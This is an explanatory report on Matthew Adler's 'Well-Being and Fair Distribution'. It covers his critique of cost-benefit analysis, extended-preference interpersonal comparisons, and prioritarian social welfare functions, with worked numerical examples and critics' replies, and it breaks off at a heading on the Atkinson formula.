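# Matthew D. Adler's "Well-Being and Fair Distribution: Beyond Cost-Benefit Analysis" (2012)

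## The book's aim and its case against cost-benefit analysis

*Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012) is a book by the American legal scholar Matthew D. Adler about how to judge large government choices, such as a clean-air regulation or a tax reform. Adler argues for a social welfare function (SWF), which ranks the possible results of a policy by how well off each person would be in each. His version would give a gain more weight when it goes to someone worse off. Economists have discussed such functions since the 1930s, but most professional policy analysts use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what a policy is worth in money to everyone it affects.

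Adler trained as a lawyer and taught at the University of Pennsylvania until 2012, when he moved to Duke, according to his Duke Law faculty profile. He had earlier defended cost-benefit analysis in *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), written with Eric Posner of the University of Chicago. Adler and Posner rejected economists' standard justification for the method and accepted that one person's well-being can be compared with another's, which many economists deny. They argued that cost-benefit analysis is a rough proxy for a society's total well-being and that the law should require agencies to use it. Where a policy affects both very rich and very poor people, they thought officials should consider adjusting the calculation or using another procedure.

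*Well-Being and Fair Distribution* is less of a reversal of the earlier work than its subtitle, *Beyond Cost-Benefit Analysis*, suggests. In *Well-Being and Equity*, the 2009–10 draft of the book, Adler quotes the earlier work: "Cost-benefit analysis is not a moral criterion." That left open what the moral criterion is, and Adler tries to supply one in the new book. Its first two chapters set up the framework and argue against its rivals. The next two define well-being and explain how to estimate it. The later chapters choose a particular social welfare function, defend applying it to whole lifetimes, and extend it to choices with uncertain results.

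### From outcomes to a ranking

The framework starts with someone who is making a choice and wants to know which option is morally best. Each option leads to an outcome, which for Adler is a simplified description of one way the world might go, since nobody can think through a complete history of the universe. An analyst might describe only each person's income, or add health and leisure.

This example has two people, Ann and Ben, and three outcomes, x, y and z. A life-history is being a given person in a given outcome, written (x; i) for person i in outcome x, so there are six. A utility is a number that measures the lifetime well-being of a life-history. The utilities below come from an example in Adler's draft, and this report adds the names and totals.

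| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| y | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| z | 9 | 7 | 16 |

Each row is now a list of utilities, and a social welfare function (SWF) is any rule for ranking the lists. The simplest rule adds up the utilities in each list and ranks x first.

The table assumes that Ann's well-being can be compared with Ben's, which Adler justifies by appeal to extended preferences, people's rankings of life-histories, including other people's. The rule that adds the numbers also requires the gaps between them to be meaningful, not just their order. If Ann's 20 is changed to 13, the six life-histories stay in the same order, but the total for x drops to 20, below the total for y.

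Some pairs of outcomes are easy to rank without settling on a rule. Adler works within welfarism, the view that we should rank outcomes only by the well-being of the people in them. So if each person is as well off in one outcome as in another, the two outcomes are equally good. Adler adds Pareto superiority, the principle that an outcome is better if someone is better off in it and no one is worse off. Outcome x is therefore better than z, because Ann gains and Ben loses nothing, and y is better than z because both gain.

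Adler admits that Pareto superiority does not follow from welfarism. Someone who cares only about well-being could still prefer an outcome where everyone is equally badly off to one where everyone is better off but unequal. Adler adopts the principle anyway, because nearly all welfarists do and because he cannot see how an outcome that is better for everybody could be worse overall. His other starting point is impartiality between persons. If Ann and Ben swapped places in x, so that the list read (7, 20), the outcome would be neither better nor worse.

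Pareto superiority cannot rank x against y, because Ann does better in x and Ben does better in y. Interests conflict like this in nearly all real policy choices. Outcome x has the higher total, but y is better under a rule that gives priority to the worst-off person. The kind of rule Adler prefers, which gives extra weight to gains for worse-off people, could rank either one higher depending on the size of that weight. He thinks refusing to rank any such pairs would be too timid, since things have surely got worse if a few very well-off people gain slightly while many badly off people lose a lot.

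Adler does not insist on ranking every pair of outcomes, though. Suppose a life has two features, such as health and leisure, each with a numerical score, and people disagree about whether to measure well-being by adding the two scores or multiplying them. In one outcome, two people both have scores of (3, 3), so total well-being is 12 by addition and 18 by multiplication. In a second outcome, the first person has (4, 4) and the second has (3, 2), so the totals are 13 and 22. A utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total well-being, can call this outcome better because its total is higher by both methods, even though one person loses. In a third outcome, the first person has (9, 2) and the second has (1/3, 1/3), so the totals are 11⅔ and 18⅑. On Adler's approach, the first and third outcomes are incomparable because the third is slightly worse by addition and slightly better by multiplication.

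The resulting ranking may have gaps, leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked, but it must be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Economists usually demand a complete ranking. Adler replies that if some pairs of lives cannot be compared, it would be dogmatic to assume that outcomes made up of those lives always can be. His framework permits gaps but does not require them, so a reader who dislikes them can rule them out. He concedes that gaps might let a person make a series of individually acceptable swaps and end up worse off than at the start, a serious worry that he leaves to the chapter on uncertainty.

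Most of these tools are older than the book. Abram Bergson introduced the social welfare function in 1938 and Paul Samuelson took it up in 1947, both believing it didn't require comparing different people's well-being. Kenneth Arrow then proved that no rule based only on each individual's own ranking of outcomes can satisfy a few seemingly mild conditions. Amartya Sen's 1970 work prompted economists to use comparable utilities again, and James Mirrlees used them in 1971 to work out how an income tax should be designed. Elsewhere in economics, suspicion of comparing people's well-being persisted, and Adler thinks it largely explains why cost-benefit analysis, which avoids such comparisons, came to dominate.

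### Adding up willingness to pay

Since 1981, US federal agencies under presidential control have been legally required to prepare a full cost-benefit analysis for every sufficiently large regulation. The basic unit of the analysis is willingness to pay. A person's willingness to pay for outcome y, starting from x, is the amount of money that could be taken from them in y to leave them exactly as well off as in x. If y is worse for them, the figure is negative, and its size is the compensation they would need. The analyst adds up these figures for everyone affected and recommends y if the sum is positive.

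Suppose a city can afford only one of two repairs. The first would make a rich resident's street a little quieter, and the resident would pay $200 for it. The second would clear the damp from a poor resident's bedroom, and that resident, who has much less to spend, would pay $100. Cost-benefit analysis favors the first repair. But Legal Planet's *Equity Weighting* (2022), a short explainer, reports that by some estimates a dollar does thirteen times as much good for a poor person as for a rich one. At that rate, the poor resident's $100 represents as much well-being as $1,300 would for the rich resident, so the second repair would do six and a half times as much good as the first.

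Cost-benefit analysis can also favour policies that leave poor people worse off. Adler (2013), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, describes a pollution rule that richer people value highly but that costs poorer people more, in higher prices or lower wages, than cleaner air is worth to them. The rule passes if the rich group's net gain is larger than the poor group's net loss. Applied strictly, the method would also put hazardous sites in poor neighbourhoods, because their residents can pay less to avoid risk. The American government avoids this by using the same monetary value for reducing anyone's risk of death, but Adler says this practice has no theoretical basis. It can also hurt poor consumers, because a safety standard set at the average value may force them to buy more safety than they want at the price.

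These examples show that willingness to pay is a poor measure of total well-being. Adler also objects that even a perfect measure of the total would leave out how well-being is distributed. In the table above, x has the larger total and y the more equal distribution, so a perfect measure of the total would favor x. Anyone who thinks Ben's 7 should count against x needs a method that also accounts for distribution.

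Analysts can repair both faults with distributional weights, multiplying each person's willingness to pay by a factor that is larger for the poor. British official guidance recommended such weights when Adler wrote in 2013, and the World Bank used them for a time. Adler does not object to them. With the right weights, cost-benefit analysis produces the same ranking as any social welfare function (SWF) that a formula can express. But the analyst must estimate everyone's utilities and choose an SWF before finding the right weights, so Adler asks why the analyst should then convert everything into dollars and back.

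### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Economists who defend the unweighted sums usually appeal to the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks devised in the 1930s, when their profession had turned against comparing one person's well-being with another's. Outcome y passes the test against x if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do. This means that some costless redistribution of the goods in y would leave no one worse off than in x and someone better off.

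One problem is that the sum of people's willingness to pay does not reliably show whether a change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Robin Boadway showed this in 1974 for an economy with a fixed stock of goods. Suppose x and y are two efficient ways of dividing the stock, meaning that no reshuffling of the goods in either could help one person without hurting another. Neither passes the Kaldor-Hicks test against the other, yet people's total willingness to pay to move from x to y will normally be positive.

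This happens because prices differ between the two outcomes. In y, people's total spending equals the value of the whole stock of goods at y's prices. Their baskets from x would together cost the same amount, since they make up the same stock. But people can usually be as well off as they were in x for less, by buying more of whatever is cheaper in y. The money left over is their combined willingness to pay for y. By the same argument, their combined willingness to pay for a move from y to x is also positive, so cost-benefit analysis ranks each outcome above the other.

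These reversals are a weaker objection to cost-benefit analysis than they seem. They can also arise when outcomes differ in goods without a market price, like clean air, but economists dispute how common they are, and Adler himself describes a way to avoid them. The analyst fixes one outcome as a reference point and measures every other outcome by what people in it would pay, or would need to receive, to move to the reference point. If money and well-being correspond closely enough, this method gives a complete and consistent ranking that respects Pareto superiority, but it gives no reason to believe the ranking is correct.

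Adler relies heavily on Sen's objection to the Kaldor-Hicks test. If the winners compensate the losers, nobody ends up worse off and somebody ends up better off, so the change is already Pareto superior and the test is redundant. If they don't, it is hard to see why the mere possibility of compensation should matter to people who have lost. Sen notes that the test grew out of debate over the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, where the losers were landlords and few people felt sorry for them, but the losers from another change could just as easily be the poorest people in the country.

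Adler argues more generally that a miserable life does not become as good as a happy one just because some change in the person's psychology would have made it happy. His objection doesn't depend on comparing different people's well-being, so it applies equally to the economists who adopted the test to avoid such comparisons. They could instead claim that a government which applies the test consistently will make everyone better off in the long run. That claim concerns which procedure officials should follow, and Adler treats it separately from the question of which outcomes are better.

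Health agencies often use another measure, the cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life marked down for ill health. Adler objects that this criterion gives no priority to the worst off and can recommend a decision even when an alternative would be better for some people and worse for none. In *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of the book, Voorhoeve (2013) finds the theoretical case persuasive but doubts that ignorance of it keeps such methods in use. An agency needs only the average improvement from a treatment to apply a cost-per-QALY threshold, but to use Adler's approach it must know the quality of life of everyone affected, with and without the treatment. For many treatments, even the average improvement is unknown.

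### What the book leaves out

The arguments so far assume welfarism, and Adler makes no sustained attempt to persuade readers who reject it. He spends only a few pages explaining why he disagrees with those who think morality forbids some ways of harming people whatever the benefits. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observed that property rights and the rule of law do not appear in the index, but thought it unfair to hold this against the book because Adler is so open about his starting point. That seems right, but it means that readers who believe rights limit what governments may do for the general good will find the case against cost-benefit analysis more useful than the case for its replacement.

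The framework also assumes that the population is finite and that the same people exist in every outcome. The second assumption fails for many large policies, such as climate policy, which affect who will be born and how many people there will be. Adler leaves these problems to a brief review in the last chapter, along with the conflict between impartiality and the Pareto principles that arises when the population is infinite.

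For most of the book, Adler also assumes that no one is responsible for how well off they are, so someone ruined by recklessness has the same claim to help as someone ruined by bad luck. He calls this a key deficit of welfarism and offers only a preliminary sketch of how to correct it.

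## Comparing well-being between persons

The table of Ann and Ben gives Ann 20 and Ben 7, which assumes that a single scale can measure both their lives. Adler has to explain where that scale comes from. He looks to preferences, because he thinks a person's well-being must have some connection with what that person would want under ideal conditions. Ann's preferences between the outcomes x, y and z rank her own life-histories, and Ben's rank his, but neither ranking compares Ann's lives with Ben's.

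Few people doubt that some comparisons of well-being between persons are true. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, point out that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and by more than an extra scoop of ice cream makes one child better off than another. The first claim compares levels of well-being and the second compares differences, and Adler wants both kinds of comparison. Leximin, which gives priority to the worst-off, requires only comparisons of levels. But the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement, makes sense only if one person's gain can equal another's loss.

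### Harsanyi's extended preferences

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed comparing well-being between persons using extended preferences, which cover other people's life-histories as well as one's own. The person who ranks the life-histories is called the spectator, and the person whose life-history is being ranked is called the subject. To compare being Ann in outcome x with being Ben in outcome y, Harsanyi's spectator imagines having Ann's income, health and tastes, then Ben's, and asks herself which she would rather have.

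Levels of well-being come directly from this ranking. Harsanyi used lotteries to compare differences in well-being. Suppose a spectator ranks life A above life B and B above life C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If C has a utility of 0 and A has a utility of 100, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, so B must also have a utility of 70. The difference between C and B (70) is then more than twice the difference between B and A (30).

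John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that such numbers exist for anyone who can rank every gamble and meets two further conditions. Mixing the same third gamble into two others must not reverse their order. And if someone prefers q to r and r to s, some mixture of q and s must be exactly as good as r. The numbers 0 and 100 are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but any other pair would put the differences in the same order.

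Harsanyi also assumed that all spectators have the same extended preferences, which gave him a single scale for everyone's lives. He used it to defend utilitarianism, but Adler points out that one can adopt his method of measurement without his moral theory.

Adler does not adopt Harsanyi's method unchanged, because nobody can become somebody else. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler 2014) gives the example of Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, who has to compare a life of Cleopatra's with a life of Shakespeare's. Sue might have been a monarch or a playwright, but she could not have been born in the first century BC, so Harsanyi is asking her to choose between impossibilities. Ignoring the features she cannot have would assume in advance that they make no difference to how well a life goes.

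People can also prefer things that have no effect on their own well-being. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, wanting him to recover, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, Parfit gets what he wanted, but his own life is no better for it. Adler sees the same problem with extended preferences. A spectator who believes in punishment might prefer being a wrongdoer in prison to being one who got away, although prison is worse for the wrongdoer.

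Harsanyi argued that people would arrive at a shared ranking if they took into account the causal laws that explain why their tastes differ. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, retell John Broome's reply that knowing the causes of a disagreement doesn't remove it. Suppose Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Even if both know exactly what makes some people love scholarship and others love money, Olga can still prefer the life of an academic who loves scholarship, and Neil the life of a banker who loves money.

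### Adler's construction

In the 2009–10 draft, Adler starts with the spectator's own lives. She ranks both outcomes and gambles over outcomes purely out of self-interest, so her wish for the stranger's recovery does not count. To rank another person's possible lives, she ranks outcomes out of concern for that person alone. For example, Sue can ask whether it would be better, for Cleopatra's sake, for Cleopatra to die of a snakebite after her defeat at Actium or live on as a prisoner of the Romans. Both outcomes are possible, and neither requires Sue to be Cleopatra.

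The draft leaves open whether acting in someone's interest means judging what is good for them or caring about them. In the 2014 paper, Adler chooses caring, which he calls sympathy and contrasts with Harsanyi's empathy. A sadist can have empathy, since it only requires imagining how someone else feels.

Adler counts a spectator's preferences only if they are well-informed and rational. She must know the full description of the outcomes, the origins of her own preferences, and anything else she considers relevant, such as what an illness feels like. She must also reason calmly and without mistakes, and her choices between gambles must fit expected utility theory. Adler does not require her preferences to be sensible, so someone who wants to spend life counting blades of grass can qualify, as can someone whose upbringing has taught them to expect nothing better than hardship. He relies partly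 on other spectators, who have not had that upbringing, to stop such preferences from deciding what is good for a person.

So far the spectator has a separate scale for each subject. Sympathy cannot connect these scales, because she would have to care only about Ann and only about Ben at the same time. Adler instead asks her to judge whether Ann in one outcome is better off than Ben in another.

Two judgements of equality are enough to convert one person's well-being scale into another's. Suppose someone rates Ann's possible lives from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 20. She judges that Ann's life at 0 is as good as Ben's at 5, and that Ann's life at 10 is as good as Ben's at 20. Each point on Ann's scale then equals 1.5 points on Ben's, so Ann's life at 4 is as good as Ben's at 5 + 1.5 × 4 = 11.

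The joined scale still has no natural zero. Multiplying every utility by 3 and adding 15 preserves the order of all levels and differences, but it turns utilities of 10 and 5 into 45 and 30, which changes their ratio from 2 to 1.5. Adler's preferred SWF depends on these ratios, so he sets zero at nonexistence. One of the spectator's own possible lives has a utility of zero if she would neither wish for it over never existing nor wish for never existing over it. He speaks of wishes because nobody can choose never to have existed. If none of her possible lives is exactly that good, she can consider gambles between a life and nonexistence. For example, if she is indifferent between life B and a gamble with a 60% chance of a better life A and a 40% chance of nonexistence, B's utility is 60% of A's.

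Finally, Adler pools the utility functions of all the spectators. One life-history is at least as good as another only if every function in the pool gives it at least as high a utility. The same rule applies to differences in well-being between life-histories. Where the functions conflict, the life-histories or the differences are incomparable.

### Jim, June and the pool

Adler mentions a case in which Jim has good health but little to spend, while June has poorer health and more to spend. The table adds scores for health and consumption, and a third life in which June is poor and ill. Jim and June are also the only spectators. Jim counts health three times as heavily as consumption, and June counts consumption three times as heavily as health. Both treat a life that scores zero on health and consumption as no better or worse than nonexistence.

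| Life-history | Health | Consumption | Utility by Jim's ranking | Utility by June's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x; Jim) | 8 | 2 | 26 | 14 |
| (y; June) | 4 | 7 | 19 | 25 |
| (z; June) | 3 | 1 | 10 | 6 |

Jim in x is better off than June in z because both spectators agree that he is. This comparison between two people doesn't require agreement about how much health matters. Jim in x and June in y are incomparable because the spectators rank them in opposite orders.

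Jim's and June's rankings disagree about some differences in well-being. By Jim's ranking, the gap between (x; Jim) and (z; June) is larger than the gap between (y; June) and (z; June), at 16 against 9. By June's ranking, it is smaller, at 8 against 19. The pool therefore doesn't determine which gap is larger. It does limit some ratios, however. For example, Jim's life in x is between about 2.3 and 2.6 times as good as June's in z.

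Real spectators will not report their weights, and nobody can observe a fully informed and rational preference, so Adler starts his estimates from what people want for themselves. If Jim would choose good health and a small income for himself over poor health and a large one, an analyst can infer that he would rank other people's lives in the same way. Analysts can then use existing data on people's choices, including risky ones, as a proxy for their extended preferences. This works only if well-being depends on features that anyone could have, such as health and income. Adler is willing to assume this for estimation but not to make it true by definition.

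### Does anyone need to become someone else?

Voorhoeve thinks Harsanyi's thought experiment doesn't require anything impossible. He imagines a woman, Zelda, whose amnesia has erased her memories and her ordinary preferences. She will soon find out that she is, and always has been, either Arthur or Bob, and she asks herself which she would rather turn out to be. If being the same person just means having the same body and brain, her question is coherent. But on some theories, personal identity, or at least people's concern for their own future, depends on continuity of memories and values. On those theories, Zelda has too little in common with Arthur or Bob to see either life as her own, and Voorhoeve concedes that Adler would be right to reject the method.

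Adler also gives an answer that doesn't depend on any theory of identity. To be well-informed, a person needs to know where her preferences came from, for example whether her parents indoctrinated her, and amnesia deprives her of that knowledge.

Greaves and Lederman think the amnesia is unnecessary. Makena can prefer being Laurence while knowing that she is Makena, just as a sick person can prefer being well while knowing that she is sick. She prefers a position in the world, not the impossible state of affairs in which Makena and Laurence are one person. They compare this with a shopper who knows that someone is spilling sugar, and who learns something about his own place in the world when he realises that he is the one spilling it. This is a good defence of the idea that extended preferences make sense, but it does not explain how to exclude the preference for being the wrongdoer in prison.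 Greaves and Lederman set that problem aside by assuming that someone can separate self-interested preferences from the rest.

Their more damaging complaint is that Adler's alternative relies on beliefs rather than preferences. When his spectator compares Ann with Ben, she forms a belief about who is better off. So, they argue, the alternative doesn't help anyone who hoped to base comparisons between people on preferences alone.

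Adler accepts that his account defines well-being partly through judgements about well-being, but he denies that this makes the account viciously circular. He compares it to saying that an object is red if it looks red to normal observers, which is informative even though the word "red" appears twice. He adds that attempts to define well-being without any value judgements have failed. Greaves and Lederman doubt that goodness works like this. They suggest that being cool may consist in people thinking you are cool, but that there must be more to a good life than people thinking it good.

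The complaint defeats a theory that derives all well-being from preferences, but Adler's theory was never purely preference-based. In the draft, he describes it as partly an objective theory of the good, because one person's eccentric preferences cannot decide which lives are better. Still, the puzzle was about comparing Ann with Ben, and for that step he gives the spectator no method beyond thinking clearly about the question.

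### Do gambles measure differences?

Suppose a spectator believes that Jim's well-being would rise by the same amount from x to y as from y to z. If her preferences over gambles measure differences in well-being, she must be indifferent, for Jim's sake, between y for certain and an even chance of x or z. But she might prefer y for certain. People are often cautious about money because an extra dollar matters less as they get richer, and critics of Harsanyi ask why people could not also be cautious about well-being itself. Harsanyi's utilities would then reflect the spectator's caution as well as the size of the differences.

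In the draft, Adler replies that the alternatives are worse. If spectators judged differences between outcomes directly, their judgements would have no connection with choice, because nobody chooses a difference. He also thinks people have much weaker intuitions about risking well-being than about risking money, and he is willing to rule out caution about well-being.

In 2014, Adler presented gambles and direct judgements as two possible strategies and left the choice between them for later work. This was a considerable retreat from the draft, whose account of differences in well-being depends entirely on gambles.

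### Who decides what is good for June?

Spectators can disagree with June about her own lives. If she prefers one of them for herself and Jim, out of concern for her, prefers another, Adler's rule makes the two incomparable. Jim's preference therefore can't reverse June's ranking, but hers doesn't settle the matter. Harsanyi required spectators to accept the subject's own ranking. Adler does not, partly for practical reasons. Under Harsanyi's requirement, if June had the same health and income as Jim but different tastes, the analyst would need to give identical circumstances different utilities, and Jim's choices for himself would no longer reveal how he ranks June's lives.

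Greaves and Lederman argue that a preference theory cannot easily allow such disagreement. Suppose Jim and June each prefer outcome w to outcome z for themselves. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Jim in z than June in w, and would rather be June in z than Jim in w. If people's own preferences settle which of their lives is better, and unanimous preferences settle comparisons between people, the ranking goes round in a circle:

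(w; Jim) is better than (z; Jim), which is better than (w; June), which is better than (z; June), which is better than (w; Jim).

Greaves and Lederman see three ways to escape, all of them costly:

- The theorist can stop treating people's own preferences as decisive about their own lives. The result is no longer a preference theory.
- Rational spectators can be required to respect every fact about who is better off, while remaining free to disagree where there is no such fact. This forces them to agree about June's own lives, but they can go on disagreeing about whether June is better off than Jim, and vast numbers of lives become incomparable.
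- Rational preferences can be required to match the facts about well-being exactly. Everyone then agrees, but only because a preference is rational if it fits the facts, while the facts are whatever rational people prefer.

Adler can accept the first of these drawbacks, since he never gave people the final say over their own well-being. In 2014 he also offered a version in which spectators defer to the subject, for readers who find his own version too paternalistic. Widespread incomparability remains possible under both versions.

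### How much can the pool compare?

Voorhoeve illustrates the problem with an Epicurean, who ranks lives by their pleasure, and a follower of Luther, who thinks the point of life is suffering and the cross. If both people's rankings count, a more pleasant life is not better than a less pleasant one. Greaves and Lederman observe that if even one person regards education as a curse, a life with more education is not better than an otherwise identical life with less. They think that in any medium-sized country, at least two people will disagree about how to rank almost any pair of lives.

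Whether Ann is better off than Ben can therefore depend on who else lives in their country. If the only person who hates education emigrates, comparisons that were impossible become possible, though nothing in Ann's or Ben's life has changed. Counting more preferences does not solve this problem. Voorhoeve reports that the published book counts possible as well as actual preferences, but Greaves and Lederman point out that no life is then better than any other if every rational ranking has a rational opposite.

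In the draft, Adler presents the gaps as a virtue. His ranking compares lives only where people with different ideas of a good life agree, and he thinks a liberal theory should respect their differences. He also expects some comparisons to remain possible unless people disagree radically. This is plausible for extreme cases, such as comparing a life of pain, poverty and isolation with a comfortable one. But a tax reform or a clean-air rule affects millions of people, most of whose lives are less extreme, so the gaps could mean that an SWF provides very little guidance on it. In 2014 Adler called pooling one plausible rule and said others needed investigation.

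Finding another rule is hard. Averaging the utilities in the table would be a compromise, but the resulting order depends on the choice of scale. The averages put June in y ahead of Jim in x, by 22 to 20. But the construction fixes only the zero of each spectator's scale, so Jim's utilities represent his preferences equally well if they are all doubled. Averaging then puts Jim in x ahead of June in y, by 33 to 31.5.

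Greaves and Lederman prove a more general result, related to Arrow's theorem about combining individual rankings. They consider rules that respect unanimous preferences, treat everyone alike and make "better than" transitive. They also assume independence, which means that the comparison of two lives depends only on how people rank those two. If people's preferences are varied enough, any such rule gives every person a veto. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't require a complete ranking, so Adler can't avoid it by leaving some pairs of lives unranked.

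They recommend giving up independence. Adler had defended it in 2014 by asking what relevant information it leaves out. To average Jim's and June's utilities, an analyst has to fix the size of a unit on each scale, for instance by giving some third life a utility of 100 on both. The comparison between Jim and June then depends on how people rank that third life, which may be the relevant information that independence leaves out.

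Voorhoeve's own proposal also uses fixed reference lives. A public authority could assign a value of 0 to death at a young age and 1 to ninety years in good health, as health economists do. Suppose someone is indifferent between ninety years with an illness and a gamble with an 80% chance of ninety healthy years and a 20% chance of early death. Ninety years with the illness then has a value of 0.8 for that person. An inability to feel pleasure might score very low for the Epicurean and quite high for the Lutheran.

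This standard makes every pair of lives within its range comparable, and the authority need not claim that the Lutheran is really better off. But it counts ninety healthy years as equally good for everyone, which Adler's spectators would be free to dispute. Voorhoeve defends it by arguing that a government can use a standard publicly without endorsing it as the truth about the good life. Accepting this defence would change Adler's aim, because he wants to use the SWF to identify which outcomes are morally better, and he cannot do so if its utilities are only a convention.

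## Three rules for ranking outcomes: utilitarian, leximin and prioritarian

If Ann and Ben have utilities of 20 and 7 in outcome x, and 12 each in outcome y, a utilitarian prefers x because its total utility is higher. Leximin first compares the utility of the worst-off person in each outcome, and moves to the next worst-off only if there is a tie. It ranks y higher because the lowest utility there is 12 rather than 7.

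A continuous prioritarian SWF transforms each person's utility so that gains count for less the better off the person is, then adds up the results. The transformation could be a square root, in which case a rise in utility from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, while a rise from 1 to 2 adds only 0.41. With square roots, x scores 7.12 and y scores 6.93, so x is still better. Logarithms give more priority to the worse off, and with them y is better, scoring 4.97 to x's 4.94.

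### Harsanyi's impartial chooser

The utilitarian rule is impartial in the sense that equal gains in well-being count equally, whoever receives them. It also favours the poor in many decisions about money, since a dollar usually does them more good. Utilitarians deny, however, that a gain in well-being itself matters more when the person who gets it is badly off.

Harsanyi supported this view by imagining someone who must choose between outcomes without knowing who she will be. She has a 1/N chance of living each of the N people's lives, so she cannot favour herself and gives everyone's interests the same weight. If she maximizes her expected utility, she ranks outcomes by average utility, which gives the same order as total utility when the population is fixed. She would prefer x, with an average of 13.5, to y, with an average of 12.

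In *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice* (2013), Adler objects that such a chooser may not care about inequality. She could be indifferent between (12, 12) and (20, 4), whereas Adler thinks an equal division of the same total is surely more just. John Rawls gave his chooser no probabilities, which makes it more plausible that she would protect the worst position. Adler thinks equal chances model impartiality at least as well. He accepts that a rational chooser may be cautious about well-being, but she doesn't have to be, and if she isn't, she is indifferent between the two divisions.

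A utilitarian can fairly reply that this assumes what Adler needs to prove. His own draft strengthens this reply because it rules out caution about well-being, so a rational person in the chooser's position would have to rank outcomes by average well-being. Adler therefore has to reject the impartial chooser altogether and find another way of thinking about fairness.

### Putting the worst off first

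Under leximin, no gain to better-off people, however large or widespread, can outweigh a loss to someone who is worse off than all of them. Neither the utilitarian nor the prioritarian rule guarantees this. Leximin also fits the egalitarian system that the philosopher Thomas Nagel described in a 1977 lecture, which gives priority to the most urgent needs "regardless of numbers".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), which Adler wrote with the philosopher Nils Holtug, illustrates the drawback of the guarantee with an example. Darsh and a group of other people have the same serious chronic illness, but Darsh is slightly worse off because he also gets tension headaches. A treatment could either stop his headaches from getting a little worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Leximin favours treating the headaches even if the group contains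 thousands of people, a decision that most people would find hard to explain to the group.

### Fairness as competing claims

Adler instead borrows Nagel's idea that people have claims to have their lives improved and that worse-off people have stronger claims. Each claim concerns a pair of outcomes, x and y. Someone who is better off in x than in y has a claim in favour of x, and someone who is equally well off in both has no claim either way. According to Voorhoeve's summary of the book, a claim is stronger the more well-being the person stands to gain and the lower the level they would gain from. The fairer outcome is the one with the greater total strength of claims in its favour.

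Adler applies this to Arthur and Bob, who have utilities of (8, 3) in one outcome and (9, 2) in another. Each man has one unit of well-being at stake, but Bob is much worse off than Arthur in both outcomes. Adler concludes that Bob's claim is stronger and that (8, 3) is better. A utilitarian counts the outcomes as equally good, since both add up to 11. The Pigou-Dalton principle recommends transfers like the move from (9, 2) to (8, 3).

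Adler's argument requires only that being worse off strengthens a person's claim when nothing favours the other side, not that the worse-off person always has the stronger claim. Arthur doesn't have more at stake than Bob, and Adler assumes that neither man is more to blame for his position. A utilitarian who rejects the conclusion therefore has to say that Bob's low well-being makes no difference to the strength of his claim.

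Adler's reason for giving Bob's claim more weight is the separateness of persons, an idea that Rawls used against utilitarianism. Someone who gives up a holiday this year for a better one next year gets something back, but Bob gets nothing back when he loses a unit and Arthur gains one, so a fair decision must be justifiable to each of them separately. This is a good reason to consider people one at a time, but utilitarians can say that they already do so by giving each person's claim a weight equal to what is at stake for that person. The separateness of persons does not by itself show that Bob's claim should weigh more, so the argument depends heavily on the judgement about Bob.

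The philosopher Larry Temkin has a rival account, in which people who are worse off than others have complaints about the outcome. On one version, the size of a person's complaint is the gap between their well-being and that of the best-off person. Suppose a transfer moves three people from well-being levels of (10, 20, 100) to (15, 15, 100). The complaints add up to 90 + 80 = 170 before the transfer and 85 + 85 = 170 after it, so by this measure the transfer is no improvement.

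Adler's more basic objection to complaints is that no change that benefits everyone can be unfair. If everyone rises from an equal but low level to higher, unequal levels, all the complaints are about the new outcome, although nobody has lost anything. He allows that equality might still have some impersonal value, but that value would not be part of fairness between persons.

### Which principles the rules break

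Three principles distinguish the rules. The table also includes rank-weighted rules, which multiply the lowest utility by the largest weight, the next lowest by a smaller one, and so on. Continuity means that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after any sufficiently small change in people's utilities.

| Rule | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Fails | Satisfies | Satisfies |
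| Leximin | Satisfies | Satisfies | Fails |
| Rank-weighted | Satisfies | Fails | Satisfies |
| Continuous prioritarian | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |

Among rules that respect Pareto superiority and impartiality, only continuous prioritarian ones satisfy all three principles.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how rank weights violate separability. Able and Baker have utilities of (50, 100) in one outcome and (54, 90) in another, while Rick, who lives far away, has 70 in both. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the lowest utility to the highest, the second outcome scores higher, by 392 to 390. If Rick has 10 in both outcomes instead, the first scores higher, by 230 to 228, because Able is no longer the worst off and the rule multiplies his gain by 2 instead of 3. The ranking therefore depends on Rick's utility, even though he is equally well off in either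 outcome.

Parfit similarly said that research into the lives of ancient Egyptians cannot be relevant to whether people should have children now. The claims account seems to support him, because people have no claims if a choice does not affect them. But Adler concedes that the strength of Able's claim could depend on how Able compares with Rick. He answers that Able's utility already includes any effect Rick's life has on Able's well-being, and that it is hard to see why Rick should count a second time. Adler finds this persuasive, but less so than his argument for the Pigou-Dalton principle.

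Leximin violates continuity because a tiny change can reverse its ranking. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, points out that leximin ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2), but ranks (1, 2) higher if the first person in (1, 3) falls below 1 by any amount. Few people have firm views about continuity as such, and the case against leximin rests mainly on examples like Darsh's headaches. Someone could also give up continuity without adopting leximin, for example by using one prioritarian rule and breaking exact ties with another.

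### The Atkinson formula

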